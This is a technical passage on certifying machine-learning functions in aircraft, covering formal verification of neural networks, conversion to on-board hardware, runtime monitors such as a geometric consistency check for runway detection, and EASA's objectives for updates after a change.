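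The researchers argue that the method satisfies several of EASA's objectives by construction. Since they check every permitted input, the generalisation gap is zero, and LM-04 needs no statistical bound. They report that Proposed Issue 03 splits LM-04 into a bound stated before testing (S-LM-06) and a check afterwards (SU-LM-14). Safety Nets meet the second part directly. The argument is weaker for LM-12, which concerns stability. Sensor noise can push an input across a rounding boundary to a grid point with different advice, and agreement with the table does not show how often this happens or whether it is acceptable. The method also cannot correct errors in the original table.

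### Why a surrogate is the easiest case

The collision-avoidance networks are surrogate models. A surrogate model copies an original, either a table or a trusted calculation, that gives the intended output for any input, so there are no labelling errors and no shortage of examples. The property to prove is that the network stays close to the original.

If the inputs are continuous and the system does not round them, checking grid points is not enough, but it can be part of a proof. Let e be the largest error at any grid point, d the greatest distance from an input to its nearest grid point, and A and B the steepest slopes of the trusted calculation and the network. Moving from an input to the nearest grid point changes the two outputs by at most A · d and B · d, so everywhere in the region

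error ≤ e + (A + B) · d

For example, a surrogate might calculate fuel flow from airspeed. If its largest error at the grid points is 2 kg per hour, the slopes of the two functions are at most 3 and 4 kg per hour per knot, and the grid points are 2 knots apart, then every airspeed in the grid's range is within 1 knot of a grid point and the error is at most 2 + (3 + 4) · 1 = 9 kg per hour. Halving the spacing reduces the bound to 5.5 kg per hour. A single input needs few grid points, but five inputs with 100 values each need 10 billion.

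Some functions have no trusted original, but engineers can still write down properties they should have. Collins Aerospace contributed three networks to the competition that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical component from sensor readings. One kind of property requires the estimate to stay within an expected range when the readings are within given ranges, and another requires it to move in the right direction when the readings change. Several solvers settled all 62 checks, proving 45 and refuting 17.

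### What can be proved about images

For the runway detector, the natural property would be "if the image contains a runway, the reported corners are within two pixels of the true ones". A solver cannot use this, because nobody can write "contains a runway" as a condition on pixels.

Developers can instead prove that small changes to one image leave the answer the same, as Le and Cao did for handwritten digits. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, did this for a prototype from Airbus. The network has about 8,000 neurons and sorts images of 32 × 32 pixels into aircraft, vehicle, person or nothing. It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly, and the researchers tried to prove that three kinds of change around each of those images would not alter the answer:

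- brightness: the same amount added to every pixel
- contrast: every pixel moved towards or away from an average value by the same factor
- noise: every pixel changed separately, up to a limit

Brightness and contrast each depend on one number, so the researchers could add a small layer in front of the network and let the solver vary that number. Noise instead lets 1,024 pixels vary independently. A proof for a large change also covers smaller ones, and a counterexample for a small change also applies to larger ones, so the researchers could skip about 60% of the solver runs. Even so, they had to allow more than six hours per run and 80 hours per image, and 48 images exceeded these limits in the brightness and noise analysis. The network was much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. The researchers find this somewhat reassuring, because outdoor light is hard to predict,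 while good cameras and filtering can reduce some of the noise.

Such a proof covers very few of the images the camera may capture. The brightness proof for one image covers a short line in a space of 1,024 dimensions. It does not cover the next frame, in which the aircraft has moved, or the same scene with a wet surface. EASA therefore calls formal methods promising for robustness (LM-13) but "limited to local evaluations" in the current state of research.

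The developer still needs statistics to draw a conclusion about operation. Suppose the developer can prove that the function's output is stable under brightness changes for 90% of 1,145 independent, representative images, counting timeouts as unproved. By the test-set bound from the earlier section, the output then has the same stability for at least about 86% of similar images in operation, at 95% confidence. The proofs are exact, but this percentage depends on the choice of images as much as any test score does. Like a noise test, a proof of stability does not show that the output is correct.

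### Adding a model of the camera

Developers can state more useful properties by putting a model of the camera in front of the network, so that the inputs are the aircraft's position and angle instead of pixels. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) does this for a network that guides an aircraft towards a runway. The developer can then check whether the guidance is right from every position in a region, which is much closer to what safety engineers need. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) also uses models that generate images from geometry.

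The competition includes a similar example for taxiing. An image generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings, then passes its image to the steering network. The example has only four inputs, and nine solvers settled all 60 checks.

These proofs cover only the images the model generates. Two numbers cannot represent every kind of light, weather and worn paint, so the developer still has to show that real images resemble the generated ones closely enough, as with synthetic test images.

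NASA's Prophecy tool derives properties from the trained network instead of relying on an engineer to supply them. According to Brat, it infers conditions under which the network seems always to give a certain output, then tries to prove that the output always follows. These conditions can reveal input regions that nobody chose in advance, but they may not match anything an engineer would recognise, such as a runway in haze.

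### How large a network solvers can handle

The results below are for α,β-CROWN, the solver that won the 2026 competition:

| Network | Weights | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Taxiing, with image generator | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Component life | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
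| Photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The time limits ranged from 100 seconds per check for the photographs in 100 and 200 classes to an average of 20 minutes for VGG-16. In the main part of the competition, the solver settled 3,164 of 3,373 checks. A network's size alone is therefore no longer a barrier. The number of weights is also a poor guide to how hard a check is, because some of the VGG-16 checks change only a single pixel and the two photograph benchmarks exclude the easiest cases.

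For images, the permitted changes are usually tiny. Developers can train networks so that their stability is provable under larger changes, but this training reduces accuracy. Ladner and colleagues tested networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. With changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel, one network was right on 83.5% of images and both right and provably stable on 66.0%. With changes of up to 8 levels, a network of the same design was right on 57.2% and both right and provably stable on 35.5%. The ordinary networks that Summers and Dinneen retrained were right about 90% of the time on a similar task. A runway detector that lost that much accuracy to gain provable stability would probably be less safe.

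An authority also has to trust the solver, which is complex software. In the main part of the competition, eight of the 13 solvers gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer. The winner gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. On one set of 200 image checks, a solver called ACT reported 200 proofs, while the next highest total was 123. The competition penalises a false proof only if another solver finds a counterexample, and the organisers of that set had removed most cases with counterexamples. The results therefore cannot show whether the extra 77 proofs are correct.

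The competition's organisers want solvers eventually to output each proof in full so that a separate program can check it. This would help certification considerably, because a checker can be much simpler than a solver. Many solvers assume exact arithmetic, but the aircraft computer rounds its results. Even a correct proof may therefore not hold for the installed network when an output is very close to its limit.

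## Carrying the evidence over to the aircraft and into service

Most of the evidence so far concerns the trained model running on the developer's computers. The aircraft carries the inference model, a converted version that runs on different hardware, and the two can produce different outputs for the same image. The developer has to show that the conversion preserved the tested behaviour. Once the function is in service, someone also has to check that conditions still match those in the training and test data.

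### How conversion changes a model

To convert a model, the developer removes the parts that only training needs, exports the rest to a neutral file format, often stores the weights with fewer bits, and compiles code for the aircraft computer. The model's outputs can change even if every step is mathematically correct, because computers round numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. Doing the subtraction first, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1, gives 1. A network layer adds up many products, and two software libraries may add them in different orders. Some processors also have a fused multiply-add instruction, which calculates x · y + z with one rounding instead of two.

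These differences are usually tiny, but the code around the network can cause larger ones. Suppose the runway detector crops a square of 896 by 896 pixels from the camera image and shrinks it to 224 by 224. If the aircraft's resizing routine places everything in the smaller image half a pixel further right than the routine used in training, the reported corners move by two pixels in the full image, which uses up the whole accuracy limit.

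Under objective IMP-04, EASA wants the developer to identify every such transformation and validate its effect. During implementation, the developer may make only optimisations that leave the model's behaviour unchanged within agreed tolerances. The developer returns any others to the learning process and verifies the changed model there. IMP-06 requires evidence that the conversion has not harmed the model's defined properties. IMP-07 requires an analysis of the differences between the two platforms, and IMP-08 requires a rerun of the test set on the inference model. A developer who repeats the complete verification on the aircraft computer can skip IMP-07.

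### Exact and approximate replication

Repeating everything on the aircraft computer is slow, and copying the training software's arithmetic exactly is expensive and works for only one version of that software. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, propose a method between the two:

1. The designer sets a limit for each performance metric and measures the trained model against it.
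2. The difference between the result and the limit is the budget for conversion errors.
3. An engineer calculates how far any single output may move without exceeding the budget.
4. The engineer runs both models on the same inputs and checks that no output moves further than that.

For the mean absolute error, the third step is simple. If f is the correct answer, f₁ the trained model's output and f₂ the inference model's, then

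mean |f₂ − f| ≤ mean |f₁ − f| + max |f₂ − f₁|

If the trained detector's mean error is 1.6 pixels and the limit is 2, the conversion may move each output by up to 0.4 pixels. Exact replication is the special case in which no output moves.

How closely the two models agree depends on how detailed the model's description is. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail: the formulas, the number formats, the order of all operations, and the processor instructions and registers that carry them out. ONNX, a common format for exchanging models, doesn't fully reach the second level because it doesn't specify what happens when a result is too large for its number format.

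They tested the method on two helicopter networks, one that estimates weight and one that estimates structural loads. The table shows the largest difference from the trained model's output:

| Number format | Weight (margin 0.008) | Loads (margin 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on an aircraft-type processor | 0.0000007, pass | 0.0000007, pass |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003, pass | 0.002, pass |
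| 16-bit integer | 0.0004, pass | 0.002, pass |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002, pass | 0.01, fail |
| bfloat16 (a shortened 32-bit format) | 0.02, fail | 0.01, fail |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02, fail | 0.03, fail |

The two entries of 0.01 count as failures although they appear to be within the 0.015 margin, perhaps because of rounding. A failure here doesn't mean that the converted model breaks its requirements. The metrics are averages, so one large difference among thousands of samples may hardly affect them.

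The margin for the weight network may be too generous. Valot and colleagues derive it from R², the share of the variation in the true values that the model explains, which was 0.841 against a minimum of 0.83. They bound the rise in mean squared error by ε² + 2ε · |bias|, where ε is the largest change in any output and the bias is the model's average error. This bound holds if the conversion shifts every output equally, but not in general. Suppose the trained model's errors on two samples are +1 and −1, so the bias is zero, and the conversion makes them +1.1 and −1.1. The mean squared error rises by 0.21, while the formula allows for only 0.01. Replacing the bias (0.017) with the mean absolute error (0.053) covers this case but reduces the margin to about 0.003. The 32-bit version still passes easily, but the 16-bit floating-point version becomes borderline.

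### What rerunning the test set shows

Running the test set on the aircraft computer is a good way to find gross mistakes, such as the resizing error above. But the developer should compare the outputs image by image, because two models with the same score may miss different images, as the retrained networks did.

Two models that give identical outputs on every test image may still differ on other images. By the rule for tests without failures, 10,000 independent images with no difference show, at 95% confidence, only that the models differ on less than about 0.03% of similar images. Ordinary test images may also never produce the extreme values that cause errors such as overflow. An 8-bit signed integer holds values from −128 to 127, so 127 + 1 overflows, and many processors return −128.

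Valot and colleagues object that IMP-08 limits the check to the test set, which may be neither sufficient nor appropriate. Comparing two models does not require labels, so the developer can also use millions of unlabelled frames and artificial inputs designed to produce extreme values. The objection is fair if IMP-08 is read alone, but under IMP-06 EASA already expects developers to need more specific methods, such as formal proof.

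### A helicopter weight estimator

*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes taking a network from training to aircraft computers. Helicopters have no on-board weight sensor, so the usual figure is a deliberately pessimistic sum of empty weight, fuel and payload. A better estimate at take-off could improve terrain warnings and help engineers calculate the remaining life of mechanical parts. The researchers assume DAL C.

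The data come from Airbus helicopters in service. Each input consists of 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, sampled twice a second for 25 steps. The network is an LSTM, a type that works through a sequence while keeping a memory of earlier steps. On 2,110 test samples it met both accuracy requirements:

| Measure | Requirement | Test result | Bound at 99% confidence |
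|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error, as a share of maximum take-off weight | below 3% | 1.9% | below 2% |
| R² | above 80% | 84.9% | above 82.8% |

For a helicopter with a maximum weight of 4,000 kg, the mean error would be 76 kg, about the weight of one passenger. Neither requirement limits the largest error, which matters more to a terrain warning than the mean error does. In the 2025 tests, the largest error of a different version of the estimator was about ten times its mean error. The same ratio here would give a largest error of about 760 kg.

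The researchers calculate that they need at least 1,811 samples for the confidence they want, assuming the samples are independent. But take-offs by the same helicopter share its sensors and engines. If each helicopter supplied ten samples with a correlation of 0.2, the 2,110 samples would provide only about as much information as 750 independent ones.

The team required the on-board version to reproduce the trained model's output exactly. They compiled nine builds for two processors, and eight met this requirement on every test sample. The ninth, which used fused multiply-add instructions, matched under a stricter compiler setting. The team then applied the trained model's accuracy results to the on-board version without measuring its accuracy separately.

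That step is sound only if the accuracy results come from the exact model that the on-board version copies. For implementation, the researchers replaced some of the network's internal functions with ones that cut off values below 0 and above 1. This makes the network faster and keeps its intermediate values within known limits, but it also changes the answers, so they note that the network may need further training. Similarly, the 16-bit builds cannot match a 32-bit model bit for bit, so their reference must be a 16-bit model, which needs its own accuracy results.

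The weights are in a separate file with a checksum, so the developer can retrain the network without changing the code. To keep this safe, the team limits how large the weights can be and uses interval bounds to show that no intermediate value can overflow. The evidence about the code then still applies after retraining, but the team needs new evidence about accuracy.

The team measured running time on both processors against a limit of one millisecond, but has not calculated the worst case, which would include delays from memory and from other processor cores. The test checks stability on only a sample of inputs, although the requirement covers every possible input. The system also needs a detector for inputs unlike the training data. The planned detector uses unsupervised learning, which is outside the scope of ED-324, and the team has left its integration with the estimator for later.

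### Monitors in operation

Monitors have to withdraw the function's guidance when conditions fall outside those the tests represent. EASA's guidance covers monitoring of the model's inputs and outputs. Valentin and colleagues, who built the pattern-based monitor for a corner-finding network, also read it as calling for monitoring of the network's intermediate computations. They argue that the network can miss the features it needs even when an image lies inside the ODD and several models agree on it.

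A monitor's value depends on how many wrong answers it catches and how many right ones it rejects. Suppose the runway detector is wrong on 1% of frames, and a monitor rejects 90% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. The crew then sees a wrong answer on 0.1% of frames, but loses the guidance on almost 6%. Tightening the threshold reduces the wrong answers the crew sees, but makes them lose the guidance more often.

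### Predicted uncertainty in a landing system

A network can also estimate its own uncertainty. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained networks that output a position and a standard deviation for each coordinate of the four runway corners. The loss penalises large errors less when the standard deviation is large, but also penalises large standard deviations, so it is lowest when the standard deviation matches the network's typical error.

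The training set had 10,093 LARD images and the validation set had 1,261, each cropped to 224 × 224 pixels around the runway. The mean error was 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, depending on the network, compared with 1.5 to 10.6 pixels for networks with a conventional final stage. The researchers chose the validation images at random from LARD's training images, which show only 32 runways, so these errors are for new images of runways already in the training set.

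The smallest of the three networks reported standard deviations of about one pixel, which were slightly too small, and the researchers suggest widening them by about 20%. If errors are normally distributed, 68% should fall within one reported standard deviation, but only about 60% do when the reported values need widening by 20%.

The reported uncertainty is least reliable where the crew most needs it. The researchers warn that, on images unlike the training data, a network can be badly wrong and still confident. They therefore added a geometric check, adapted from one that satellite navigation receivers use to find faulty signals:

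1. Software finds the aircraft position and attitude that best fit the four reported corners and the runway's known shape.
2. It calculates where the corners should appear from there.
3. It divides each remaining difference by its standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up.
4. If the sum is too large, it rejects the answer.

Four corners give eight numbers, and the aircraft's position and attitude take up six, which leaves two for checking. For normally distributed errors, the sum s then exceeds a threshold t with probability

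P(s > t) = e^(−t/2)

A threshold of 13.8 would reject one good frame in 1,000, or an average of 0.6 frames in a 600-frame approach. If the true errors are 20% larger than the reported standard deviations, it would reject about 8 in 1,000, or five frames per approach. The uncertainty estimates therefore affect how usable the check is, as well as how safe.

To test the check, the researchers moved the far end of the runway 184 m from its true position in the calculations. The check clearly separated these cases from normal ones, which is encouraging, but the test covers only a single large fault that they chose themselves. Errors that are consistent with each other are harder to catch. For example, if all four corners match the view from 300 m closer to the runway, the sum is small and a position that is 300 m wrong passes the check. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that correlated errors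 weaken the check and can make a fault undetectable, and they call for further validation on real images.

### What verifies a monitor

Many monitors are themselves learned or tuned from data, so they need evidence of their own:

| Monitor | Part that depends on data | Possible evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD limits, such as sun elevation | the limits, if the developer sets them from data | ordinary software tests, and expert review of the limits | conditions that are not in the ODD |
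| Detector for unfamiliar images | all of it | tests on unsuitable images that it has not seen | kinds of image that nobody collected |
| Predicted uncertainty | the standard deviations | comparison with actual errors at new airports | confident errors on unfamiliar images |
| Geometric check | the standard deviations | ordinary tests of the formula, and deliberate faults | errors that fit a different aircraft position |

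Even a simple limit may come from data. The weight estimator's ODD can exclude conditions where its data are sparse or its answers poor. In a companion paper, *Towards Learning Assurance for In-Flight Machine Learning-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Mechouche, Fabre and Valot (2026) reduce the sensor data to a simpler table so that classical methods can set safety limits. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) presents a method for deriving the whole ODD description from data by a fixed formula. Such methods are repeatable, but they cannot distinguish an unsafe condition from one that nobody recorded. If the data also contain errors, the monitor may accept exactly the conditions in which the function fails.

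To test a monitor, as with a second channel, the developer needs many wrong answers for it to catch, but a good detector produces few. The developer can add deliberate faults, such as the 184 m shift, though these cover only the failures someone has thought of.

A second learned monitor added to check the first would itself need to be verified. It seems better to base the case on monitors that engineers can verify largely by conventional means, such as a calculation of the sun's elevation or the geometric check, and to treat learned ones as an extra. Conventional monitors need care too. The printed algorithm for the geometric check reverses the final comparison, so a program that followed it literally would reject consistent answers and accept inconsistent ones. The text describes the rule correctly, and ordinary requirements-based tests would catch the error at once.

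### What recorded flights reveal

Recordings from service show how operating conditions differ from those in the training and test data. If a monitor usually rejects 20 of 1,000 approaches a month and then rejects 50, something has probably changed. Perhaps the lens is dirty, the route is new or the season is different. The recordings also provide images of conditions missing from the data and show how common each condition is.

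Some changes leave the inputs looking normal. An ageing engine, for example, may need more power to lift the same load. Every reading stays within its usual range, but a weight estimator trained on data from newer engines may report too high a weight. Finding this error requires a reliable figure for the true weight, and no helicopter has a sensor that supplies one. Similarly, if an airport moves a runway threshold and the aircraft's database is out of date, the detector may find the runway's new corners correctly while the guidance is wrong.

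How the system chooses which approaches to record also matters. Suppose a detector is wrong on 100 of 100,000 approaches and a monitor catches 90 of those errors. If the system saves only the approaches that the monitor flags, engineers will see 90 errors, all caught, and may conclude that the monitor catches every error. The other ten are silent errors, which trigger no recording and which the crew may not notice in good visibility. Saving a random 1% of approaches would give only about a 10% chance of capturing at least one of the ten.

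A better method is to compare the detector's output with the satellite position on every approach and save the approaches where the two disagree. Like a second channel, this comparison would still miss errors in a shared runway database. A small random sample is still useful for estimating how common each condition is, because difficult approaches are overrepresented among the saved ones.

### What to redo after a change

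A change in the model or its surroundings can invalidate part of the evidence. EASA calls for an impact assessment before anyone reuses a trained model (RU-01), and sets out which objectives apply again after four types of change:

| Change | Data | Learning | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New place of use, such as another airport | redo for the new conditions | redo, except the choice of architecture and training method | redo nearly all |
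| New function, such as detecting drones as well as aircraft | redo | redo | redo |
| New version of the training software | keep | redo | redo |
| New aircraft computer | keep | keep | redo |

In every case, the developer also has to repeat the final checks that the data and the verification are complete.

Whether a new airport counts as a change depends on the ODD. If the ODD lists 40 named runways, a 41st is outside it and needs new images, labels and tests. If the ODD covers any runway within certain ranges, the new airport may already be inside it. The operator should still check how often fog and low sun occur there, and whether the surroundings resemble those in the data.

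A new camera doesn't exactly match any of the four types. The closest is a new place of use, for which EASA expects no new ODD parameters and no change to the data quality requirements. But a different camera may change the blur, noise and image size, so the developer should review both the ODD parameters and the data quality requirements. The developer can limit the work by flying the old and new cameras side by side. Once the developer has measured the new camera's alignment, the aircraft's recorded positions provide labels for both sets of images, and the developer can compare the detector's errors frame by frame.

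After retraining on new data, the developer has to check the new data the same way as the old and repeat the tests and any proofs about the network. Suppose the old detector misses 100 of 10,000 test images and the new one misses 80. The new one may detect 70 of the images the old one missed but miss 50 that the old one detected. If most of those 50 come from one airport, crews there will have a worse detector than before. The safety engineers therefore need to examine the new misses separately before approving the update, even if the average score has improved.
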